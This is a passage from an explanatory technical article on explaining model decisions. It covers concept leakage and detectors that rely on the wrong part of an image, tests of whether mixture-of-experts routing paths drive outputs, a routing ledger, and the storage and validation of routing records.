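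To estimate leakage, an analyst trains one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores. The estimate is the first classifier's average log loss on new cases minus the second's. Log loss is higher when a classifier gives the correct label a lower probability. If the losses are 1.2 and 0.9, the estimated leakage is 0.3.

Makonnen and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which they controlled how much extra information leaked into the scores. The estimates fell as they reduced this leakage in nearly all settings, most consistently with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. Errors in the classifiers can distort the estimate. It can be too high if the first classifier uses the true concepts badly, and too low if the second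 misses a pattern in the scores, so an estimate near zero doesn't prove that the scores are free of leakage. Makonnen and colleagues leave tests on real-world data to future work.

The measure covers only information about the label, but a score can also reveal other concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) calls this inter-concept leakage and distinguishes it from task leakage, which concerns the label. For example, if the "has wings" score is higher for birds with long beaks, a tree could branch on beak length at a node named "has wings".

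### When leakage may be acceptable

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, because real lists of concepts are usually incomplete. If a list for classifying animals doesn't include "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles. To be accurate, it has to get the missing information some other way.

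He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency means that the extra information covers what the listed concepts leave out about the label. Localization means that each concept has its own part of the representation, which a person can change without destroying the extra information. The wing score of 0.63 fails the second condition because a single number encodes both the concept and the species, so correcting the concept erases the information about the species.

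To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that penalises wrong label predictions when every concept is set to its true value. He proves that minimising this term achieves sufficiency under certain assumptions, including that localization already holds. He has no direct way to guarantee localization, but suggests that it tends to follow because networks are biased towards simple solutions.

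His main example is a bird classifier with only 22 labelled concepts plus 500 unnamed numbers. It was 73.31% accurate when trained with the extra term, compared with 47.61% for a model with almost no leakage. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and the leaky one became more accurate as people corrected its concepts. Corrections had little effect on this kind of model when it was trained without the extra term.

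He also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky model shared 4.31 of them with the non-leaky one, while two non-leaky models trained from different starting points shared 4.45. This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named concepts in a similar way to the non-leaky one. The comparison doesn't show how much the unnamed numbers contribute, since 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones.

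The defence is convincing for someone who wants an accurate model that accepts corrections, but less so for someone who has to explain an output. Espinosa Zarlenga says that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage explains its predictions only partially. But the output of such a model depends only on the named concepts, so those concepts can explain it completely, even when it is wrong. In his leaky model, the 26-point advantage comes from information missing from the explanation.

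He accepts that such explanations are partial but still considers them useful. That is reasonable if the reader knows how much is missing, so the explanation should include a note that the model also uses unnamed information, along with the accuracy of a model restricted to the named concepts. He also leaves open the concern that leakage can let a model rely on accidental correlations. He considers this concern legitimate but not specific to concept-based models. An auditor would still need to check for such correlations.

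### When the detector looks in the wrong place

A concept score can be free of leakage and still measure something other than the concept it is named for. Suppose the "has wings" detector responds to sky. Most winged animals in the pictures are in front of sky, so its answers are usually correct. Rounding the scores wouldn't help, because a "yes" would still mean that the detector had found sky. The detector could also pass the random-concept test, since sky is more useful than a random phrase for telling birds from cats.

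Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, study this problem by changing parts of the input that should be irrelevant to a concept. They use three kinds of change:

- An algorithm alters everything outside the concept's region in whatever way changes the score most. This is the most severe test, but the altered picture may look like nothing the model would meet in practice.
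- The researchers compare the picture with other real pictures that have the same true answer for the concept, and record the largest difference in score. Some difference may be justified, for example if a leaf hides half of one bird's wing.
- They cover the region of an unrelated concept, and separately the region of the concept itself, then compare the effects.

Suppose a wing detector gives a picture a score of 0.90. If covering the wings lowers the score to 0.88 and covering the sky lowers it to 0.30, the detector depends mostly on sky. Raman and colleagues found that many concept-based models fail tests like this, even on data without accidental correlations that would reward relying on other parts of the picture.

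The table shows which tests would expose three different faults in a bird classifier.

| Fault | Random phrases | Hard against soft tree | Two-classifier estimate | Covering regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The "has wings" score also contains the species | No, it compares whole sets of concepts | Yes, with the path and the concept | Yes, as a total for all concepts | Only if the extra information comes from outside the wings |
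| Any set of phrases would work as well | Yes | No | No | No |
| The "has wings" detector responds to sky | No | Only if its scores also leak | Only if its scores also leak | Yes |

Covering regions requires someone to mark where each concept appears in the picture, and it doesn't work for concepts that apply to the whole picture, such as "blurred". It also can't identify what the detector responds to within the correct region. A "has wings" detector that depends on the colour of the wings would pass the test, because covering the wings hides their colour too.

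## Checking that the path determined the output

In a decision tree with hard branches, the path determines the output. Two loan applicants who follow the same branches reach the same leaf and get the same decision, however much they differ otherwise. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, two inputs can follow the same path and produce different outputs, because the selected experts also process the part of the hidden state that, as Ye and colleagues showed, has no effect on the router's choice of experts.

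An analyst can measure how much a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model's output depended on the path by changing the path and rerunning the model.

### Tests that change the path

An analyst can run these tests in order:

1. Suppress one step. Prevent the router from choosing a particular expert for one token in one layer, then recompute everything that comes after. If the step was incidental, the output will stay almost the same.
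2. Change the route. Replace the experts selected in that layer with the same number of others, and recompute again. If the route was incidental, the next word will have about the same probability whichever experts the model uses.
3. Repeat with random steps of equal size. Any damage to a network can change its output, so the analyst also suppresses the same number of randomly chosen experts. If the original step was incidental, suppressing it will have no more effect than suppressing the random ones.

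A change in layer 5 alters the hidden state that the router in layer 6 reads, so the rest of the path may change too. An analyst therefore has to recompute the later layers to learn whether the output would change. Recomputing only one router shows just whether that router's selection would change.

The usual measure of the change in output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

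where $p(v)$ is the original probability of the next token $v$ and $q(v)$ is its probability after the change. If nothing changes, $D$ is zero. If two words had 50% each and the change moves them to 59% and 41%, $D$ is about 0.016. A move to 89% and 11% gives about 0.47.

A small effect in the first test doesn't prove that the step did nothing. In the tree for "x1 or x2", if both inputs are 1, changing either one alone leaves the output at 1. Similarly, when the analyst suppresses an expert, another part of the model can produce nearly the same result.

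### Sending tokens along other routes

In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the second test on a large scale. They had models solve mathematics problems and kept one correct solution for each problem. For each token, they took the 32 experts with the highest router scores in one layer, added random noise to the scores, and selected the top few again. They repeated this to get 32 alternative routes, each with as many experts as the original. For each route, they reran the rest of the model and recorded the probability of the next token in the correct solution.

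They sorted the tokens into three groups by the average probability over the alternative routes: "confident" (above 90%), "ambiguous" (between 50% and 90%), and "fragile" (50% or below). These results are for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects 8 of 128 experts.

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Probability with the model's own route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
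| Probability with the best of the 33 routes | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| How often the model's own route was the best | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The route in this layer made almost no difference for nearly four in five tokens. For the fragile tokens, the best route raised the probability of the correct continuation by 20.4 percentage points. The increase was smaller in the first layer (11.4 points) and a middle layer (12.8 points). In the last layers of three other models, it ranged from 11.8 points in gpt-oss-20b to 24.9 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

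Yoon and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the router is uninformative on the tokens where its choice matters. On fragile tokens, the model's own route was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time, compared with 3% for a route picked at random, but it was among the best ten 36.7% of the time, compared with 30% for a random pick. One possible reason is that the alternatives are random variations on the model's own route, so the extreme results, good and bad, come from the variations. The gap of 20.4 points also depends on picking the best route after seeing the answer, which a router can't do. The gap is still good evidence that the output depends on the route, because otherwise all 33 probabilities would be equal.

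They also retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, to select the better routes more often. This changed how often Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b solved competition problems within a given number of attempts. The choice of route can therefore affect whole answers as well as single tokens.

The importance of a step therefore varies from token to token. A different route would have changed the next word for some tokens but not for others. The routing record alone doesn't show which tokens these are, so the analyst has to rerun the model with other routes for the tokens that matter.

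### When different experts produce the same result

Different selections of experts can produce similar results, which is one reason a change of route may have little effect. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, studied models made by merging several specialised versions of an MoE model into one set of weights. Merging changed the selected experts in 26.5% to 54.3% of cases, depending on the model and the merging method.

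To see whether such changes matter, the researchers ran the merged model's experts on the same hidden state twice, once with the specialised model's selection and once with the merged model's own. The experts that differed between the two selections produced nearly unrelated outputs, but the combined outputs pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity between 0.896 and 0.976.

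Two selections often share several experts, which makes their outputs similar anyway, so this is weaker evidence of redundancy than it looks. Wang, Gu and colleagues therefore tested random selections with the same number of shared experts and the same weights. Their similarity was 0.112 to 0.147 lower, but still about 0.75 or higher. Much of the similarity would therefore arise with random substitutes, and the rest shows that the routers chose better substitutes than chance would.

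Restoring the specialised models' routes changed accuracy on science questions by between −1.56 and +1.17 percentage points, and none of these changes was clearly different from zero. Each test used 64 to 256 questions, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

The same test did detect damage that the researchers caused on purpose. They shuffled the router's scores among the experts in some layers of a merged OLMoE model, then restored the original routes. Restoring them recovered 12.5 to 14.8 points of accuracy when four layers had been shuffled, and 26.6 to 32.8 points when all 16 had. Shuffling a single layer did no reliable harm. A path can therefore matter a great deal as a whole even when no single step seems to, so an analyst who tests only one layer at a time could wrongly conclude that the path had little effect on the output.

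*Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) also provides evidence against treating experts as interchangeable. It compares how well the selected experts fit a token with how well an alternative set does, where the alternative has the same number of experts and they are used equally often. The alternative set's error was larger in all 18 comparisons, with a median of 1.28 times the selected experts' error. But the smallest ratio was only 1.01, and a worse fit doesn't necessarily change the output.

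Training can reach the same quality with different routes. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), by Ternovtsii and Bilak, finds that five routing designs led to language models of equivalent quality, within one point of perplexity. In small emotion-recognition models, *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that a design change raised the average number of experts effectively in use from 1.88 to 3.25 without a significant change in accuracy. These results don't show that a trained model would do equally well on another model's routes, because its experts have adapted to the tokens they received.

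The equifinality paper also cites an earlier finding that, in DeepSeekMoE, the top expert's output had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the output of all six selected experts. Using the top expert alone raised perplexity by only 5%. In such a model, the top-1 path may account for most of what the selected experts contribute.

### A few experts for every subject

A path is also a poor explanation of a particular output if almost every input takes it. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for experts that a model uses regardless of subject. They sorted the questions in MMLU, a test with 57 subjects, into nine domains, such as mathematics and biomedicine, and averaged the router's weights over each domain. They then picked the experts that ranked near the top in more than 80% of the domains and whose rank was high and stable.

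In the layers that Wang, Xu and colleagues list for three models, between two and five experts met these conditions. They call such a group a "standing committee". In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the total routing weight. In a middle layer of OLMoE, two experts received 29.7%.

They also compared the top experts of each pair of domains with the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared experts divided by the total number of distinct experts across the two sets. The average was about 0.87 in all three models. At that average, two sets of eight experts would share seven or eight. A record of the top experts would therefore look much the same for a legal question and a chemistry question.

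The sharing may be less extreme in ordinary text. By default, the researchers recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words, such as "Answer:". If these prompts did, the repeated token would account for part of the overlap. Lasy and colleagues did find that routing depended little on the subject across whole texts, but this could happen without a committee, since experts can ignore the subject and still share the tokens equally.

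Wang, Xu and colleagues tested whether the committee matters by suppressing its members in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and rescaling the weights of the remaining experts.

| Suppressed committee | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| Layer 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| Layer 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| Layer 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

The model clearly needs these experts, but the test doesn't establish the researchers' suggestion that they do the reasoning. After the last intervention, only 5% of the answers the model did give were correct, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the intervention may have damaged its ability to produce an answer in the right form. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't systematically suppress other experts for comparison, either chosen at random or matched for how often the model uses them. Without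 that comparison, we can't tell whether these particular experts matter or whether removing any group with as much weight would have the same effect.

Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* that a model with a single MoE layer can route by subject, sending each of a set of simple factual tasks to its own expert. In their experiments on artificial data, however, tasks matched experts much more clearly when the training objective explicitly rewarded the match.

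### Suppressing and steering named experts

If an expert is named after a concept, the analyst can also test whether changing that expert affects outputs related to the concept. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, did this in small models with eight layers of 1,024 experts. Their router uses cosine similarity, as in their semantic-anchor design, but compares tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space.

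Each expert measures the hidden state along one direction and adds a multiple of another direction to it. The researchers named an expert by finding the words that its output direction makes more likely, such as "before, after, prior, earlier" for one temporal expert. When they inspected all 8,192 experts, they found a single clear meaning in only about 15% and classed 65% as moderately polysemantic, although they describe the experts as monosemantic by construction. The interventions below therefore concern some of the clearest cases.

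| Intervention | Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | Set the most heavily weighted expert in one layer to zero | After "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", the probability of "brain" fell from 15.6% to 3.9% |
| Steering | Move the token's position towards a temporal expert | The total probability of temporal words rose from 17% to 49% |
| Suppression | Prevent the router from choosing one expert | The probability of temporal words fell by 33.7% with one expert, and that of geographic words by 23.2% with another |
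| Surgery | Replace the output direction of a geographic expert | The probability of geographic words fell by 45.8%, with no change on unrelated prompts |

Steering shows that an expert can produce temporal words if the model uses it more. There was an increase on 98% of 44 prompts, including unrelated ones such as the start of a sentence about a recipe. But the expert may have had no part in the model's original output for a given prompt. Suppression is better evidence about a path the model actually took, because it removes a step and shows what is lost.

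Suppressing the experts for numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover" had almost no effect (−0.0% and −0.4%). Ternovtsii and Bilak explain that the router rarely selected these experts on the test prompts. A fitting name therefore does not show that an expert contributed to a given output, and an analyst should check the routing record before crediting the expert.

Suppressing randomly chosen experts had no effect on any of the four categories, but this control was too easy to pass. A token uses at most about a dozen of the 1,024 experts in a layer, so a randomly chosen expert would usually have been inactive anyway. A more useful control would suppress another expert that the router had selected for the same prompt with a similar weight.

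Paths run through several layers, so it also matters whether the effects of their steps add up. Steering towards a temporal expert in one layer and a number expert in another had nearly the same effects as steering towards each separately. When two experts were in the same layer, the effects interfered. Steering towards a temporal expert alone raised the probability of temporal words by 567%, but also steering towards a geographic expert in the same layer reduced the gain to 41%. The researchers attribute this interference to the steering method, since moving a token's position changes its distance from every expert in the layer.

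These effects don't depend on the special router. In a model with an ordinary linear router, Ternovtsii and Bilak got comparable results by adding a constant to one expert's score. They first had to run prompts through that model to find suitable experts, whereas with the special router they could identify them directly from their positions in the shared space. All these models have at most 84 million parameters and learned from Wikipedia articles, so the interventions may work less well on the larger, more complicated experts in current models.

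### A ledger of routing decisions

Suppression can also show how one step of a path affects later steps. Normally this influence is hard to trace, because the router reads the same hidden state that the rest of the model uses for everything else. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, give each token a second, much smaller vector that only the routers read. This persistent state has 128 numbers and starts at zero. In layer $\ell$, the router computes its scores from the hidden state $x_\ell$ and the persistent state $s_\ell$:

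$$z_\ell = W_x x_\ell + W_s s_\ell.$$

After each MoE layer, a small trained component proposes an update $u_\ell$, and the model adds it to the state, keeping every number between −5 and 5:

$$s_{\ell+1} = \mathrm{clip}(s_\ell + u_\ell,\, -5,\, 5), \qquad \Delta s_\ell = s_{\ell+1} - s_\ell.$$

The write $\Delta s_\ell$ is the change actually made to the state. If a number in the state is 4.8 and the proposed change is to add 0.6, the number stops at its limit of 5, so the write is 0.2.

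Because the state starts at zero, the state at layer $L$ is the sum of all earlier writes. The part of the margin between experts $a$ and $b$ that comes from the state is therefore also a sum, with one term per write:

$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot s_L = \sum_{\ell < L} (w_a - w_b)\cdot \Delta s_\ell,$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the router's weights for the two experts on the state. Javat and Kazakov call this list of terms the routing ledger.

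Suppose the state has only two numbers and layer 4 must choose between experts 3 and 2. The difference between their weights is (0.5, −1).

| Source | Write | Calculation | Contribution to expert 3's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | (0.8, −0.5) | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 | +0.9 |
| Layer 2 | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Layer 3 | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.1 | +0.2 |
| Whole state | (1.6, 0.1) | 0.5 × 1.6 − 0.1 | +0.7 |

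If the hidden state contributes −0.4, the total margin is 0.3 and the router selects expert 3. Without the write from layer 1, the margin would be −0.6 and the router would select expert 2. Without the write from layer 3, the margin would be 0.1 and the router would still select expert 3. These predictions hold only if nothing else changes. In a full run, removing the first write could also change which experts are selected in layers 2 and 3, which could in turn change the hidden state and the later writes.

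Javat and Kazakov built their mixture-of-experts models from two small dense ones, SmolLM2-135M and Gemma-270M. Each has about 1.4 billion parameters, with 296 million active per token in the SmolLM2 version and 411 million in the Gemma version. In each layer, the router selects two of 16 experts for each token, and one additional expert processes every token. The researchers trained each version three times from different random starting points, on about 30 billion tokens each time.

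The persistent state adds less than 1% to the calculations per token. Perplexity rose by 0.19% in the SmolLM2 models and fell by 0.06% in the Gemma models. The Gemma models' results on other tasks varied too much to rule out a loss of more than one percentage point. Running time is harder to predict, as processing a single sequence took about 20% longer in the SmolLM2 models but was faster in the Gemma models.

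The routers use the state. When Javat and Kazakov removed its contribution to the scores, the two selected experts changed in 87.6% of routing decisions in the SmolLM2 models and 69.9% in the Gemma models. When they halved the contribution, about 29% and 35% changed. But they held the hidden state fixed and didn't rerun the later layers, so these figures measure the effect on the next step of the path, not on the output. In a control version whose state keeps only the latest write, full removal still changed about 72% and 58% of the selections, so most of this dependence doesn't require a long history.

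To measure the effect on the output, they undid a single write for one token and recomputed everything after it. They did this for 96 routing decisions in each family, each time undoing the write with the largest contribution in the ledger, positive or negative. The margin changed by an average of 0.276 in the SmolLM2 models and 0.426 in the Gemma models. These changes were 0.140 and 0.328 larger than the average for three control writes: one chosen at random, one of similar size and one from a similar depth. The ledger therefore identifies writes that matter more than most to the routing decision.

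The output itself changed much less, so a write can clearly affect the path while only slightly affecting the next word. The KL divergence averaged 0.0016 and 0.0162, roughly equivalent to moving two equally likely words to 53% and 47% in the first case, and to 59% and 41% in the second. The control writes were compared only on the margin, so the comparison doesn't show whether a random write would have changed the output just as much.

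The ledger is exact only for the persistent state. It omits everything that reaches the router through the hidden state, and it doesn't show what the 128 numbers mean. An entry can show that layer 1 favoured expert 3, but not which concept was responsible.

This score also isn't the best guide to what an intervention will do. A gradient-based score multiplies each write by the margin's sensitivity to small changes in the state at that point, so it includes effects through the layers in between. Javat and Kazakov undid every possible write in one trained model from each family and compared the results with both scores.

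| | SmolLM2 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the measured effects: ledger | 0.369 | 0.823 |
| Rank correlation with the measured effects: gradient-based score | 0.769 | 0.890 |
| Most influential write identified: ledger | 25.0% | 80.2% |
| Most influential write identified: gradient-based score | 77.1% | 84.4% |

The ledger would be enough to document how the state contributed to a decision. The gradient-based score is better suited to choosing which step to suppress, although it requires a separate backward pass for each decision examined. Analysts can also apply this kind of score to ordinary MoE models without a persistent state by ranking the outputs of earlier components instead of writes. In those models, the score's rank correlations with the measured effects were 0.721 and 0.782, so analysts can trace the influences on a routing decision without rebuilding the model.

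## Recording paths while the model runs

An applicant may dispute a bank's refusal a year later. By then the bank may have retrained its decision tree, and the operator of a language model may have replaced the model twice. How well anyone can explain the old decision depends on what the program recorded at the time.

### What to store

| Item | Loan tree | Mixture-of-experts language model |
|---|---|---|
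| Choices | The number of the leaf | The numbers of the selected experts, for each token and layer |
| Version | The version of the tree | The versions of the model and of the software that runs it |
| Input | A reference to the application as it stood that day | The exact token numbers |
| Concept names | The version of the list that names the tests | The version of the list that names the experts or paths |
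| Close choices | How far each value was from its threshold | How far the last selected expert was ahead of the first rejected one |

In a tree with hard branches, a leaf number records the whole path, because only one route leads to each leaf. The number can only be interpreted alongside the tree's version, since leaf 3 may be a refusal in one version and an approval in the next. For a soft tree, the record also needs the branch probabilities and leaf biases.

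For a language model, the log should store the token IDs as well as the path, because the same text can correspond to several sequences of tokens. A word that the model wrote as two tokens may become one when a program tokenizes the text again, and a path recorded for one sequence doesn't fit the other. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report this problem from training a model to carry out long tasks on the command line. The program around the model also changed the spacing in earlier commands when it sent them back. In the run they audited, 2.6% of tokens came from a history that the program had tokenized again.

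Concept names change more often than models do. Suppose an analyst labels an expert "dates" in March and corrects the label to "dates and spices" in June. If each record gives the version of the names in use at the time, a reader can see both what the customer was told in April and what the analyst would say now. The names can stay in a separate list.

The record should mark which choices were close, because those might have gone the other way. An analyst can use the stored application to calculate how close a tree's choices were, but a router's margins are lost after the run unless the program saves them.

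### How much space the record takes

The loan tree has five leaves, so one byte is enough to record which leaf each decision reached. A tree with 1,024 leaves needs two bytes per decision, or 2 MB for a million decisions. A forest of 300 such trees needs 600 bytes per decision, because it records a leaf number for every tree.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the size in bytes is

$$\text{tokens} \times \text{layers} \times \text{selected experts} \times \text{bytes per expert number}.$$

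Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers and selects 8 of 128 experts in each, so every token produces 384 expert numbers. Each number fits in one byte, which can hold values from 0 to 255, so the record takes 384 bytes per token. It takes 768 bytes with two-byte numbers and 1,536 with four-byte numbers. The smaller gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers and selects four experts in each, so it needs only 96 bytes per token with one-byte numbers.

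Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, keep such records while training Qwen3-30B-A3B and report a maximum of 48 GB per training step, which matches the formula. Each step covers 256 problems with eight answers each, and a problem and its answer together have at most 32,768 tokens. That makes at most 67.1 million tokens, which at 768 bytes each take 51.5 billion bytes, or 48 GB if a GB is $2^{30}$ bytes. Most answers are shorter, and in a speed test a step processed about 20 million tokens, for which the records would take about 14.5 GB.

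Storing all the hidden states would take far more space than storing the routing record. In gpt-oss-20b, a hidden state consists of 2,880 numbers. At two bytes per number, the hidden states from 24 layers would take 138,240 bytes per token, 1,440 times as much as the routing record. For a million tokens, the hidden states would take 138 GB and the routing record 96 MB.

The routing record is still much larger than the text. A token ID fits in four bytes, so the 384-byte record for Qwen3-30B-A3B is 96 times as large as the ID. A service that processes a billion tokens a day would add 384 GB of records daily.

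Margins can take little storage if the operator is selective about what to keep. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, one two-byte margin per layer adds 96 bytes per token. A single bit per layer, set to 1 when the choice was close, adds only six bytes. Keeping the weights of all eight chosen experts in each layer at two bytes each would add 768 bytes, twice as much as the one-byte expert numbers.

### When the overhead stops being small

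Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EPIC*, calculate the storage for a batch of 512 responses from the same model. Their figures are in the first and last rows of the table, and the middle row is calculated from the formula.

| Bytes per expert number | Bytes per token | 512 responses of 9,000 tokens | 512 responses of 18,432 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 1.65 GB | 3.375 GB |
| 2 | 768 | 3.30 GB | 6.75 GB |
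| 4 | 1,536 | 6.59 GB | 13.50 GB |

These sizes are for a single copy, but the software holds several copies at once while it collects the records, pads them to a common length and joins them. It may also reserve a buffer for the largest number of tokens the system could handle, regardless of how many it is handling.

Li and colleagues propose a training method that needs no routing records. In their experiments, the process that coordinates the training used 93.0% less memory with this method than with four-byte records. That comparison covers all the memory the process used, so the records account for only part of it.

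An archive can avoid most of this overhead because, unlike training software, it doesn't have to hold a whole batch of records ready for use. The program can convert the expert numbers to single bytes as soon as it receives them, then write each response to disk without padding.

Recording takes little extra time, because the router has to choose the experts anyway and the program only copies its choices. Yang and colleagues report that it adds less than 3% to the time spent generating text. Ma and colleagues measured 3.45% more time per token over a whole training step, including the time spent using the records. The next section gives the measured overhead of recording the router's weights as well as its choices.

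### Why developers already keep these records

Developers began to collect routing records to make reinforcement learning more stable. In this kind of training, a language model writes answers to problems, a program scores them, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. A serving engine, such as SGLang or vLLM, generates the answers quickly. Separate training software, such as Megatron, then recalculates the probability of every token and updates the model's weights.

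Both programs use the same weights but get slightly different numbers. Computers round as they add, so a sum depends a little on the order of the additions, and the two programs add in different orders. In a mixture-of-experts model, this difference can change which experts the router selects.

Suppose a layer selects two of four experts, and the serving engine computes scores of 2.000, 1.499, 1.500 and −1.000. The engine selects experts 1 and 3. If the training software computes 1.500 for expert 2 and 1.499 for expert 3, it selects experts 1 and 2. Training would then adjust expert 2, which wasn't used to produce the answer.

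Ma and colleagues prevent this with a method called rollout routing replay. The serving engine records its selections, and the training software has to use the same experts. It still calculates their weights from its own scores:

$$g_i = \frac{I_i\, e^{s_i}}{\sum_j I_j\, e^{s_j}},$$

where $s_i$ is the training software's score for expert $i$, and $I_i$ is 1 if the serving engine selected that expert and 0 if it didn't. Because the training software calculates the weights itself, the record needs only the expert numbers.

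Replay halved the KL divergence between the two programs' token probabilities, from 0.0015 to 0.00075. A dense model from the same family had a divergence of 0.00064, so most of the extra disagreement in the mixture-of-experts model came from its routing. With one update per batch, three of the four training runs without replay collapsed, and none of the four with replay did.

### Recording a path or reconstructing it

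An operator who has kept only the input could run it through the model again and record the path. Measurements by Ma and colleagues indicate how reliable this would be. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B in SGLang, then ran the same tokens through Megatron and compared the experts selected in each run.

About 10% of the router's choices differed, and 94% of tokens had a different selection in at least one layer, so a reconstruction would rarely get a token's whole path right. Most individual steps would still be right, because the average token had only about six differences among its 384 selected experts, or less than 2%.

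The differences are concentrated in certain tokens and layers. The digits 0 to 9 averaged between 14 and 17 differences each, with 0 the highest. This makes the paths of digits the hardest to reconstruct, although someone investigating a wrong sum would want them. Ma and colleagues suggest that hidden states change more sharply while the model calculates, which makes the routing less stable. Across layers, the average difference rose from 0.02 in the first to 0.21 about three quarters of the way through the model.

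Rerunning the input on the original serving engine should help reproduce the path, but doesn't guarantee it. An engine processes requests from many users together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order of its calculations. A close choice between two experts may therefore depend on how many other people were using the service then, and nobody can recreate those conditions a year later.

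If there is no record, an analyst can rerun the input several times with different batch sizes and report only the steps that stay the same. The analyst should state in the explanation that the path is a reconstruction.

Even a good record can be ambiguous if the model changes halfway through an answer, as happens in training when the developer updates the weights while long answers are in progress. The engine usually processes the first part of the answer again with the new weights before it continues, so that part has two paths. Its words came from the old path, while the new path shaped the stored results that later words draw on. Ma and colleagues explain that a faithful replay needs both. The same could happen when a customer's conversation continues after an update, so the operator should store the model version with each part of a conversation and record both paths for any part that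 is processed again.

Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by stopping all generation before each update, so that no single request runs on two versions.

### Which serving engines return the record

Developers can already get routing records from two widely used serving engines, SGLang and vLLM. Ma and colleagues captured theirs from SGLang. Li and colleagues used an older version of vLLM and added a feature from a newer one.

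Recording still takes some engineering. Yang and colleagues worked with slime, a training framework built on SGLang, and the basic functions for recording and replay were already available. But they had to write the code that collects the records over many turns, matches them to the tokens and handles missing records.

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own framework with ten others for training AI agents. Six of the eleven support routing replay (verl, slime, MOLT, SkyRL-Agent, rLLM and LEGO-RL), and Du and colleagues found no report of it for the other five. This support is all for training, so an organisation that only buys access to another company's model would have to ask that company for the routing records.

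When a conversation continues, the engine reuses cached results for the earlier text and doesn't run the router on those tokens again. Ma and colleagues therefore store the expert numbers with the cached results. Otherwise, the record of each turn would be missing its beginning. The expert numbers add little memory, taking 768 bytes per token compared with 98,304 for the cached results.

### Records that are wrong or incomplete

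Du and colleagues found two faults in their own records while training a coding agent. An early version recorded every selection one position away from its token. In the phrase "due on Tuesday", this error could assign the path for "on" to "Tuesday", so that a date would be explained as a preposition.

An offset like this is easy to introduce. Yang and colleagues point out that their engine returns one row fewer than there are tokens, because the last token of a response doesn't predict anything. If a program pairs rows with tokens starting from the wrong end, every pair is off by one.

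The table compares the three configurations that Du and colleagues tested. The second column shows how closely the token probabilities in the training software followed those in the serving engine. The last two columns compare the recorded experts with the ones the model selected live.

| Routing replay | Correlation of token probabilities | Experts in common | Same top expert |
|---|---|---|---|
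| Off | 0.9946 | n/a | n/a |
| On, shifted by one position | 0.7503 | 8.3% | 2.6% |
| On, correctly aligned | 0.9993 | 99.6% | 98.5% |

The shifted records made the training software less accurate than it was with no records, even though replay was switched on and seemed to be working. Du and colleagues say that the only way to tell a correct record from a shifted one is to compare it directly with the model's live selections. A developer could at least have noticed from the lower correlation that something was wrong, but would have no such warning with an archive that nobody replays.

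The other fault was missing data. Du and colleagues had reserved a buffer for the records that was about a quarter of the size their type of model needed. When it filled up, the program wrote zeros instead of reporting an error. The share of routing decisions recorded fell as responses got longer, and was only 24% before anyone noticed. A larger buffer raised it above 99.8%.

Zeros are a poor way to mark missing data because expert numbers usually start at 0, so a missing entry looks the same as a selection of expert 0. In an audit, expert 0 would then seem to be involved in most of the long answers.

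A few routine checks would catch both faults:

- Compare the number of rows with the number of tokens. Yang and colleagues do this for every response. It finds missing rows, but a shifted record of the right length passes.
- Check that each layer's entry contains the right number of different experts. A router can't select the same expert eight times for one token, so a row of eight zeros must be an error.
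- Plot the share of tokens with a valid record against their position in the response. A buffer that is too small shows up as a drop towards the end.
- Rerun a sample of inputs and compare the selected experts, then shift the record by one position each way and compare again. The unshifted record should match far better. The gap between 99.6% and 8.3% is so wide that a small sample is enough.

The operator also has to decide what to do when a record is missing. Yang and colleagues stop the whole batch, since leaving out only the affected responses would bias the training data towards those that were easy to record. A bank could likewise hold back a decision until its record is complete. A chat service probably can't hold back its replies, but it can explicitly mark the record as missing.

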